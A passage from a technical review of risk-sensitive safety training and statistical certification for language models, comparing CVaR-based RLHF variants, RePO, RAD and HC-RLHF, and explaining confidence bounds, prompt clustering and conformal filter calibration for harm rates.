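| Of all outputs pooled together | 0.1 | 0.1 |
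| Of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Of the prompts, ranked by harm probability | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The pooled figure is never lower than the other two, because the worst 1% of all outputs is at least as harmful on average as any other 1%, including the worst answers to each prompt or all the answers to the worst prompts. A pooled limit is therefore the strictest of the three for a given mix of prompts. Like the average harm rate, though, it can fail when the mix changes. If B's bad prompt grew to 1% of traffic, B's pooled CVaR would rise from 0.1 to 1. To protect users whatever they ask, an operator would have to limit the CVaR of every prompt separately. B would fail that test because its bad prompt has a CVaR of 1, the maximum.

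Risk-averse RLHF, a method from 2024, averages the CVaR of each prompt, as in the second row. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this objective but makes α an input to the model, so an operator can choose the degree of caution after training. A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α. At α = 5%, each answer that scores above the threshold raises it by one unit and each answer below lowers it by 19, so the threshold settles where 5% of answers score below it. Answers above the threshold all count the same, so training distinguishes only among those below it. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and report that one adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for individual risk levels.

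The score in this method is the reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the lowest-scoring answers may be unhelpful rather than harmful. The objective also averages over prompts, so a prompt like B's, which always fails, counts for only a thousandth of it.

### Rectified policy optimization

Peng and colleagues return to the first version of the Safe RLHF objective, which requires every answer to have a cost c of at most zero. This condition holds exactly when E[c₊] = 0, where c₊ = max(c, 0). Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), therefore penalizes E[c₊] instead of E[c], so safe answers can't offset harmful ones. In their example, a model gives two equally likely answers with costs of −10 and +5. The mean cost is −2.5, but the mean of c₊ is 2.5.

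At each training step, RePO divides the sampled answers into two groups. Answers that cost zero or less train the model only for helpfulness. For the others, the update weighs cost against reward with a factor λ, which then changes by the rule

λ_new = min(λ_old + step size × average c₊, λ_max)

Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, RePO's λ never falls. It grows until no sampled answer is unsafe or λ reaches its maximum.

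*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also sets negative values to zero, but only after averaging. Its penalty depends on max(E[c], 0), which is zero for the model with costs of −10 and +5. The paper argues that enforcing the limit on each sample would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". That is a reasonable objection to a limit on the single worst answer, but it doesn't really apply to RePO, which penalizes the average violation.

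Because RePO averages violations over prompts, it constrains each prompt less strictly than it first appears to. All prompts share the same λ, and the guarantee for each prompt holds only if the average violation reaches exactly zero. Until then, the remaining harm could all come from a few prompts. But a low E[c₊] still limits the tail, even with signed costs. It bounds the CVaR at every α, and by Markov's inequality, at most a fraction E[c₊] / t of outputs can have a cost of t or more.

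Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains directly on preference pairs, first for one objective and then for the other. The cost model scored one answer to each prompt in the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. GPT-4o judged answers to a separate selection of prompts, most of them from other test sets.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Mean cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
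|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO ended up with similar mean costs, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. This would be expected if less of RePO's training went into making safe answers even safer. The reward model also rated RePO's answers as slightly more helpful than those of the starting models, and Safe RLHF's as somewhat less helpful. In the experiments on safety compensation, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe near the end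 of training under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

These results are encouraging, but GPT-4o still judged 28% of the answers from RePO's Alpaca model unsafe, and the cost model used to grade the answers had also been used in training. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectifier alone. That seems too strong, because the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was a model released by Dai and colleagues, not one trained under matched conditions. Part of the gain may also come from putting more weight on safety overall, since RePO's λ can only rise. A Safe RLHF run with a stricter cost limit would have helped separate the effect of that extra weight from the effect of the rectifier.

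### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which Chittepu and colleagues propose in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, is based on stochastic dominance. It pools the costs of outputs over all prompts and compares them with the costs of a reference model, in this case the same model before reinforcement learning. At each level q, the new model is either better or worse than the reference, and RAD distinguishes the two kinds of gap:

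G = ∫ w(q) × (Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q))₊ dq (improvements)

R = ∫ w(q) × (Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q))₊ dq (reverse violations)

Suppose three outputs of the new model have harm scores of −12, −3 and 8, and three of the reference model have scores of −5, 1 and 5, where lower is better. Matching them by rank gives improvements of 7 and 4 and a deterioration of 3. With equal weights, the average improvement G is 11/3 and the average deterioration R is 1. The weights w determine which risk measure the method targets. The options include weights for the mean, CVaR and several gradually rising spectra. Training then maximizes reward subject to G ≥ κ, where κ is the required improvement.

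This constraint alone does not guarantee that risk falls. The exact relationship is

ρ_w(new) = ρ_w(reference) − G + R

so an improvement of at least κ follows only if the reverse violations R vanish. Consider a reference model whose outputs all cost 0, and a new model with 99% of outputs at −20 and 1% at +300. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, G is 0.09 × 20 / 0.10 = 18, comfortably above a κ of 10. But R is 0.01 × 300 / 0.10 = 30, so the CVaR has risen by 12. The old problem of safe outputs offsetting harmful ones has come back inside the tail. Chittepu and colleagues state the condition clearly and say that R typically approaches zero as training converges, but the constraint does not enforce this. Even complete dominance would apply only to the pooled distribution, so the answers to a particular prompt could still get worse.

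Training with this constraint requires calculating how G responds to small changes in the model. RAD treats G as an optimal transport problem, which finds the way to move probability from one distribution to another with the lowest total penalty. Moving a unit of probability between a new cost x and a reference cost y carries a penalty of (y − x)₊, and matching outputs by rank minimizes the total. The best matching can change abruptly when two costs swap ranks, so RAD adds an entropy term that matches each output partially with several others. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this smoothed problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of matches until each has the required total.

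The resulting update gives each sampled answer a bonus on top of its reward:

λ × Σ_i w(q_i) × (−∂G/∂Q_i) × 1[c ≤ Q_i]

The sum runs over quantile levels q_i, and Q_i is the new model's cost at level q_i. The last factor is 1 if the answer's cost is at most Q_i and 0 otherwise, so lower-cost answers receive more of the bonus. With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, answers in the safest 90% receive the full bonus, and those in the worst 10% receive less.

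Two features of this update weaken its effect on extreme outputs. First, leaving aside the smoothing, ∂G/∂Q_i is zero wherever the new model is worse than the reference, because G counts only improvements. The constraint therefore puts no direct pressure on the quantiles where R is positive, which can improve only as a side effect of pressure elsewhere. Second, the exact derivative of a quantile divides by the density of costs at that point, which is unknown, and RAD omits this factor, so the bonus depends on an answer's rank and not on the size of its cost. The worst answer in a batch gets the same bonus whether its cost is 20 or 400, whereas an exact CVaR gradient would penalize it in proportion to its excess over the VaR. Using ranks probably makes training more stable, but it discards much of the severity information that CVaR was chosen to capture.

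*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile of one or more rewards.

### Results on Qwen2.5-3B

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven choices of weights and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. They set κ to 10 and, because the reference model's mean cost was about zero, gave Safe RLHF a matching cost limit of −10. The cost model evaluated answers to test prompts from BeaverTails, the dataset it was trained on. GPT-4o-mini then compared pairs of answers to requests from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. In the table, a positive reduction in risk means the RAD version did better than Safe RLHF on the measure it was trained for. Spreads are standard deviations over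 three training runs.

| Weights | Safe outputs | Reduction in own risk measure | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 ± 5% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0 ± 6.9% | 39.8 ± 8.4% |
| VaR (90%) | 88 ± 10% | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6 ± 10.6% | 31.8 ± 9.7% |
| CVaR (worst 10%) | 97 ± 0% | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6 ± 7.8% | 24.9 ± 6.6% |
| Linear | 94 ± 3% | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2 ± 2.8% | 28.9 ± 13.4% |
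| Wang | 96 ± 0% | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7 ± 1.7% | 25.5 ± 8.1% |
| Power | 96 ± 1% | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4 ± 2.0% | 20.7 ± 2.7% |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1% | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0 ± 6.1% | 19.9 ± 2.2% |

Safe RLHF produced 93% safe outputs and the reference model 55%, both with spreads that round to zero. The CVaR version therefore reduced unsafe outputs from about 7% to 3%, a difference well beyond the variation between runs. It did so with a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, by 12.5 ± 2.8 on the scale of the table's risk column. A developer who compared only the means would have picked the model with more unsafe outputs. (The risk figures are not in ordinary cost units and use unnormalized weights, so their sizes are not comparable from row to row.)

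The VaR version was the weakest on the BeaverTails prompts and varied the most between runs. This fits the theory, since a constraint near one quantile does little to limit the outputs beyond it. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the gains come from weighting the tail and not from comparing distributions as such. However, the two methods use different reinforcement learning algorithms, and there were only three runs.

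RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF is smaller on HarmBench, the more independent test. Only the power and exponential versions lead by margins that look larger than the noise, at about 10 and 8 percentage points. The CVaR version leads by less than 4 points, with spreads of 7 to 8 on each figure, so its clear win on familiar prompts may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Safe RLHF and every RAD version easily beat the reference model.

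### Helpfulness and scarce tail samples

The CVaR version gained safety but lost some helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues report that the VaR, CVaR and linear versions won fewer comparisons against Safe RLHF when the reward model judged helpfulness, while the other four were about level. They suggest that the loss may be acceptable in medical or legal uses. Judging by the reward model's scores, the loss does not seem to come simply from refusing more often. The CVaR version's answers were safe on 96% of the prompts where they earned the higher reward, compared with 98% where they earned the lower one. Liu, Wu and colleagues likewise warn that too much caution can needlessly reduce helpfulness or variety in casual conversation and creative writing, and recommend a larger α for such uses.

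A more basic difficulty is that few samples carry information about the tail. A batch of 128 answers, the size in RePO's training plots, has about 13 answers in its worst 10% and only one in its worst 1%. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula divides by α, so at α = 1% each tail answer gets 100 times the weight, and a single mistake by the judge can dominate an update. RAD draws only two answers per prompt, far too few to estimate the worst 10% for that prompt. It pools the samples from all its processors before computing quantiles, which is practical but limits the method to the tail of the pooled samples. Liu, Wu and colleagues instead train a threshold network on many prompts to estimate where each prompt's tail begins, although its estimate for an unusual prompt may be poor.

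Neither approach provides direct evidence about harms that almost never occur in training. A harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only about 1.3% of batches of 128 answers. Training can still reduce such harms if they resemble more common ones, but the tail constraint mainly reduces failures frequent enough to appear in a batch. As with the mean, a developer who wants a CVaR limit at a stated confidence level has to establish it separately on held-out data.

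## Certifying an average harm rate from a finite sample

Training under a constraint gives a developer an estimate of the finished model's average harm rate. Certifying the model requires an upper limit on the true rate, with a stated level of confidence. The formulas for this limit are old and simple, but it is hard to collect enough answers and to draw them from enough different prompts.

### What a confidence bound covers

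A test samples a model's answers to randomly drawn prompts and uses their harm scores to compute an upper bound on the average harm rate. At 95% confidence, the bound must be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever the true rate is.

The probability that the true value lies within one particular 95% interval depends partly on what was likely before the test, so it need not be 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people commonly read the 95% as that probability. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate models violate a limit and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, while the other 100 meet the limit and each has a 50% chance of passing. On average, 45 bad models and 50 good ones pass, so nearly half of the certified models violate the limit even though the test passes only 5% of bad models, as designed.

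Like the expected-cost constraint itself, the bound holds only for the prompt mix, decoding setting and judge used in the test.

### Counting harmful answers

When every cost is 0 or 1, the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If x of n independent answers are harmful, the upper bound is the rate u at which a result of x or fewer would have a probability of only δ:

Σ_{k=0}^{x} C(n,k) × uᵏ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ

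Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With no harmful answers, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, so

u = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

Since ln 20 is about 3, the 95% upper bound after n clean draws is about 3/n. A two-sided interval reserves half of δ for errors in the other direction, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. Certifying a harm rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about three million clean draws, and each harmful answer increases the number of draws needed.

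| Harmful answers in n draws | 95% upper bound | Draws needed to certify 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 17.0 million |

The developer has to fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who plans three million draws, finds one harmful answer and continues to 4.7 million in the hope of finding no more gives the model a second chance to pass. If the true rate is exactly 10⁻⁶, the model passes this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

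The minimum number of draws is also a poor choice for a model that occasionally causes harm. The pharmacy assistant has a true average harm rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%. With the minimum of 299 draws, it passes only if every answer is harmless, which happens 22% of the time. With 3,000 draws, the test allows up to 20 harmful answers, and the assistant passes about 92% of the time.

Angell and colleagues' results under greedy decoding amount to one harmful answer out of 313 for Olmo-3-7B and three for Phi-4. If the requests were a random sample of their kind, the 95% upper bound on Olmo's harm rate would be 1.5%, so we cannot conclude from this test that Olmo is safer than Phi-4 under greedy decoding.

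Many evaluations instead use a normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. This approximation relies on the central limit theorem and fails badly for rare harms. When all outcomes are the same, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so ten harmless answers would give an upper limit of zero on the harm rate, even though the true rate could be higher. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

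Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider needlessly wide. That is good advice for measuring accuracy but less so for certifying safety, because their simulations drew the true rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so few cases resembled a harm rate near zero. When no harm is observed in n outputs, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 2.7/n. If the true rate is just above that, the bound falls below it 6.7% of the time instead of the stated 5%. Clopper–Pearson never exceeds its stated error rate, so it seems the better choice for certification even though its interval is slightly wider.

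### Bounds for graded costs

Clopper–Pearson doesn't use severity scores, but other bounds do. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, set out two for independent costs between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[c] ≤ c̄ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where c̄ is the mean cost in the sample. For costs between a and b, the added margin is b − a times as large. The margin depends only on n and the range, so a model whose answers all cost nearly the same gets no credit for it. The empirical Bernstein bound does give credit, because it uses the sample variance V:

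E[c] ≤ c̄ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The estimated variance could be too low. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the bound contains ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) because it allows for two possible errors, one in the variance and one in the mean.

The table compares the three bounds at 95% confidence when costs are 0 or 1.

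| Bound | No harm in 3,000 draws | 15 harmful in 3,000 draws | Clean draws needed to certify 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.10% | 0.77% | 3.0 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.29% | 1.14% | 8.6 million |
| Hoeffding | 2.23% | 2.73% | 1.5 trillion |

The pharmacy would expect about 15 harmful answers in 3,000 draws, and with that count only the Clopper–Pearson bound would certify its 1% limit. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws, which makes Hoeffding's bound impractical for certifying very low rates.

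The ranking of the bounds can change when harm is scored on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 15 harmful answers each score 0.25, the empirical Bernstein bound on the mean score is 0.50%, while the Clopper–Pearson bound stays at 0.77%. Clopper–Pearson still bounds the mean score because the mean never exceeds the share of answers that score above zero.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

All three bounds require independent draws, which means a fresh random prompt for every answer. Testers often send the same prompt many times instead, because prompts are expensive to write and answers are cheap to sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variance. For m random prompts with K answers each, the estimated average harm rate has a variance of

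( Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)] / K ) / m

where h is the harm probability of a random prompt. Var(h) is the variance between prompts, and E[h(1 − h)] is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. Raising K shrinks only the variance within prompts, while raising m shrinks both.

In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Setting the temperature to zero would remove the variance among answers to the same question. Miller advises against this because it changes the model being measured and can increase the variance between questions. In another of his examples, it moves the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

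For the pharmacy, Var(h) is 0.0003 and the variance within prompts is 0.0047, so only about 6% of the total lies between prompts. That sounds negligible, but it adds up when prompts repeat. If ρ is the share of variance between prompts, K answers per prompt multiply the variance of the estimate by

1 + (K − 1) × ρ

compared with the same number of answers to different prompts. With 30 random prompts and 100 answers each, the factor is about 7, so the 3,000 answers are worth only about 430 independent ones. Models A and B from the earlier example are the extremes. All of A's variance is within prompts, so more answers are as good as more prompts. All of B's is between prompts, so asking the same prompt again tells the tester nothing.

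A tester who has seen no harm can't estimate ρ and has to allow for a model like B. If m random prompts each give K harmless answers, the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts that yield any harm in K draws is 3/m. That share is never lower than the average harm rate, so the average is also at most 3/m. The two are equal when each prompt either always or never fails, and in that case drawing more answers per prompt doesn't tighten the bound. The three million clean draws needed to certify a rate of 10⁻⁶ must therefore come from three million independently drawn prompts, unless the tester makes an assumption about how harm is spread across prompts.

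Suppose one of the models in the experiment by Angell and colleagues had given only harmless answers to its 313 requests, with 10,000 answers to each. Those 3.13 million answers would support an upper bound of about 1% on the average harm rate for the wider population of similar requests. The bound would be about 10⁻⁶ for the 313 requests themselves, weighted equally, because the choice of requests no longer adds uncertainty. A test report that doesn't specify which of these two rates it means can be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

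At the other extreme, all the draws can go to a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson to that prompt's harm probability. In one experiment, the researchers sent Llama-3.2-3B a request for dangerous chemical information, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting, and used a list of forbidden words to detect harm. They observed no harm at any temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, but the upper bound rose from 3.8% to 5.2%, presumably because fewer complete answers fitted into the budget. The formula implies about 95 answers at the lowest temperature and 69 at the highest.

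Nazeri and colleagues also add up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers that a guided search finds, which gives a lower bound that needs no confidence level. At a temperature of 1.0, this bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁷. That prompt's harm probability could therefore lie anywhere in a range of five orders of magnitude.

Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent samples. Test sets often contain several versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on mathematics questions. The score on 100 questions from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten questions from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the questions as independent stayed about as wide as before,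 and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between related questions. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. But the method needs many clusters to work well. In Qiu's test, which had ten templates, resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%. Widening the intervals with a value of ρ estimated from other questions worked better, giving 93% to 98% coverage on concentrated test sets.

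That correction failed for a different score, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. Safety tests that count a prompt as failed if any of several answers is harmful may have the same problem, although the evidence comes from mathematics and a single small model. If a test finds no harm, the clustered standard error is also zero, and the cautious upper bound on the harm rate is 3 divided by the number of independent clusters.

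### How HC-RLHF tests its own model

HC-RLHF trains a candidate model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. To make a pass more likely, the candidate maximizes reward under a stricter version of the expected-cost constraint in Safe RLHF:

mean cost + b × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit and b sets the safety margin. The margin is deliberately pessimistic, because training keeps checking the constraint on the same data and can come to satisfy it by luck. Chittepu and colleagues set

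b = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_S / √S

where B is the batch size, S is the number of held-out prompts and each t is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.28 at the 90% confidence they use. With a batch of 128 answers and 4,000 held-out prompts, b is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the candidate has to aim for a mean about 5 points below the limit.

The final test samples an answer to each held-out prompt and calculates

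U = mean cost + t_S × standard deviation / √S

The procedure returns the candidate if U is at or below the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. In the same example, this margin is 0.2 points, so a candidate that met the training constraint should normally pass easily. The guarantee holds even if training failed, since a bad candidate should fail the test, but it requires using the held-out data only once. A developer who keeps adjusting the model until it passes on the same prompts creates a multiple-testing problem.

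Chittepu and colleagues tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 with Llama-3.2-3B, using 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 held-out samples for the safety test. On a large separate dataset, Safe RLHF's models met the first three limits and violated the two strictest, while HC-RLHF's models met all five. Each limit had only one trial. Safe RLHF also trains to the limit itself, so its models can be expected to slightly exceed the limit some of the time. A comparison with Safe RLHF trained to a stricter limit would show how much the safety test adds.

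They also ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training samples and a limit of 0, and no run returned a model that violated the limit. They report a failure rate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0, which gives the collapsed interval that Bowyer and colleagues warn about. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. This is just below the guaranteed maximum of 10%, so 30 runs are barely enough to support the guarantee.

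The runs were not fully independent, because bootstrap resampling drew every training set from the same pool of data. A bigger limitation is that every candidate passed the safety test and was in fact safe, so the result would have been the same without the test. Checking the guarantee directly would require running the test on candidates whose true mean cost is slightly above the limit and counting how many pass.

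### When the t-test passes a dangerous model

HC-RLHF's proof assumes that the cost estimates are normally distributed. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable approximation for the mean of a large sample, by the central limit theorem, but how large the sample has to be depends on the tail of the cost distribution.

Suppose each answer costs −1, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cost of +20,000. The true mean is

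0.9999 × (−1) + 0.0001 × 20,000 ≈ +1

which violates a limit of zero. A test with 4,000 draws misses the rare answer with probability 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 67%. When it does, every cost in the sample is −1, the standard deviation is zero, and U is −1. The test passes the model. Its error rate is therefore 67% instead of the promised 10%.

Such a large error is unlikely with the costs that HC-RLHF uses, because they come from a learned cost model whose scores probably stay within a few tens of points of zero. If the harmful answer cost +20 instead, the mean would exceed zero only if at least 4.8% of answers were harmful, and 4,000 draws would then contain about 190 of them. The t-test works well there. It becomes dangerous when costs measure real damage and rare disasters score thousands of times higher than ordinary mistakes, which is also when a limit on the average makes the most sense.

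Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume normality but requires a known range for the costs. In this example it adds a margin of about 339 points, so the test would reject the model. It would also reject a safe model whose answers all cost −1. Certifying that safe model at 90% confidence would take about 460 million draws with Hoeffding's inequality and about 140,000 with empirical Bernstein. It would take about 46,000 with Clopper–Pearson, if the tester treats any cost above −1 as a disaster.

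Clipping a learned cost model's scores to between −20 and +20 would reduce Hoeffding's margin to about 0.7 points with 4,000 draws. That margin seems acceptable for a bound that doesn't assume normality, although the certificate would then cover the clipped scores instead of the original ones.

### What Certifiable Safe RLHF proves

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also promises provable safety, but its theorem concerns optimization and involves no sample. The method trains the model to maximize

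J_R − λ × max(J_C, 0)

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C is the expected cost minus its limit, and λ is a fixed penalty weight. The theorem considers a policy that maximizes this expression exactly. If rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, it concludes that the policy exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit.

The proof works only if some policy within the limit has a nonnegative expected reward, which the stated assumption doesn't guarantee. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty larger than R, so its total is negative. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its total is its expected reward, which can also be negative. For example, let R = 1, ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. If the only policy within the limit has an expected reward of −1, and another has an expected reward of +1 but exceeds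 the limit by 0.15, the second has the higher total, −0.5. Doubling the required λ to 2R/ε repairs the proof.

The larger problem is that the theorem's conditions aren't met in practice. Training a language model doesn't find an exact optimum, and the paper uses a moderate λ chosen by experiment instead of the value the theorem requires. Its cost model scores answers from 0 to 1. Even if rewards lay between 0 and 10, a λ of 30 would guarantee only that the mean cost is within 0.33 of its limit, which is a third of the scale. In the paper's experiments, a λ of 30 already pushed many answers to low rewards.

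The theorem still gives a reason to choose this kind of penalty, because it shows that a fixed weight can in principle enforce the limit. HC-RLHF's guarantee, by contrast, comes from testing the finished model and does not cover how good the training is. A developer could combine the two by training with the fixed penalty and then running a held-out test.

The available test results could support such a certificate. On 120 unseen adversarial prompts, the method's own cost model rated 14 of the trained model's answers unsafe. If the prompts were independent draws from a wider population, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate would be about 18%.

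*Certifiable Safe RLHF* comes closer to a guarantee for a usable system when it applies the same penalty to each of several drafts and returns the one with the highest total. The guarantee assumes that the exact optimum is found, which a computer can do when choosing among ten drafts. But it applies only if at least one draft is within the cost limit, and it covers only the cost model's score, which may be wrong.

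### Reading a harm rate in a system card

Developers often publish harm rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model and its test results at release. A rate alone isn't enough to calculate a bound. Suppose a card reports that 0.1% of answers to test prompts were harmful. The table shows what we could conclude from this figure under different test designs.

| Test behind the 0.1% | 95% upper bound |
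|---|---|
| 1 harmful answer to 1,000 prompts | 0.47% |
| 10 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts | 0.17% |
| 100 harmful answers to 100,000 prompts | 0.12% |
| 100 prompts with 100 answers each, all 10 harmful answers from one prompt | 4.7% |

The last row treats each prompt as one observation, because the only independent evidence about other prompts is that one prompt out of 100 failed. It has as many answers as the second row, but its bound is almost 30 times as high.

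Miller recommends that evaluation reports state the number of questions and the standard error, plus the number of clusters when questions are related. In 2024 he described Meta's Llama 3 technical report as a notable exception for including confidence intervals, though he thought its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because they ignored clustering. Reports of harm rates should also state the number of answers per prompt, the decoding setting and the judge.

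Comparisons between models need the same details. If one model gives 10 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts and another gives 20, the difference could be due to chance. If both had the same true harm rate, 30 harmful answers would be split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time. When both models have answered the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, which usually gives a more precise comparison because models tend to do badly on the same questions.

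## Calibrating filters and decoding settings to a risk limit

A developer can also reduce harm without retraining the model by adding a filter that scores each finished answer. The system returns the answer if its score is below a threshold and declines to respond otherwise. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so the developer wants the highest threshold that keeps the risk within its limit. The developer can use labelled answers to held-out prompts to find such a threshold and support a guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

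### Setting one threshold

Suppose a developer draws 999 prompts at random, samples one answer to each and asks experts to label the answers. Declining counts as harmless, so raising the threshold can only let more harmful answers through. In its basic form, conformal risk control uses the highest threshold at which

(harmful answers delivered + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is harmful. With a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most 9 of the harmful answers in the sample. The next user then has at most a 1% chance of a harmful answer, however good or bad the model and the filter are, as long as the new prompt comes from the same mix as the labelled ones.

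That 1% is an average over all the samples of 999 prompts the developer might have drawn. If the unfiltered model is well over the limit and the filter's scores vary continuously, about 46% of samples lead to a threshold with a true harm rate above 1%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit can use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead, which allows only 4 harmful answers.

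This procedure compares many thresholds on the same data, but it needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the harm rate can only rise with the threshold. The true rate therefore crosses the limit at a single point. The developer chooses a threshold that exceeds the limit only if the bound at that point is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Conformal tail risk control

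In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to CVaR, the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. They treat human ratings as the true loss. People can't rate answers while users wait, so the filter relies on a machine score instead.

For each calibration prompt, the model generates candidate answers, and the method drops those that are low-quality or too similar to others. People rate the rest, with higher ratings being worse. At each threshold t, the method keeps the candidates with a machine score below t and records the worst human rating among them. If no candidate passes, the system declines to answer and the rating is 0. A higher threshold keeps every candidate that a lower one did, so the worst rating can't fall as t rises. Suppose three candidates have machine scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and human ratings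 of 0, 0.5 and 0.2. The worst rating is 0 at a threshold of 0.2, and 0.5 at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7. It doesn't fall even though the machine ranks the last two candidates in the wrong order.

Each threshold now has one number per prompt. The CVaR estimate is the mean of the highest share α of these numbers, and the upper confidence bound adds a margin of

z × s / (α × √n)

Here n is the number of prompts, z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and s is the standard deviation of the numbers after raising every number below the VaR to the VaR. With 6,000 prompts, α = 10% and s = 0.1, the margin is about 0.02. The method chooses the highest threshold such that the bound is within the limit at that threshold and every lower one. Because the calibration used the worst rating in each set, the operator can deliver any candidate that passes, such as the most informative one.

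To save computation, Chen and colleagues recommend sampling answers in deployment until one passes the filter, but this guarantee doesn't cover that rule. Suppose that one in 1,000 answers to some prompt passes, and that every answer that passes is harmful. A calibration set of 40 candidates contains no passing answer 96% of the time, so the prompt usually counts as harmless in calibration. But a system that keeps sampling until an answer passes will always deliver a harmful one. An operator can avoid this mismatch by building the same kind of candidate set in deployment and declining to answer if no candidate passes.

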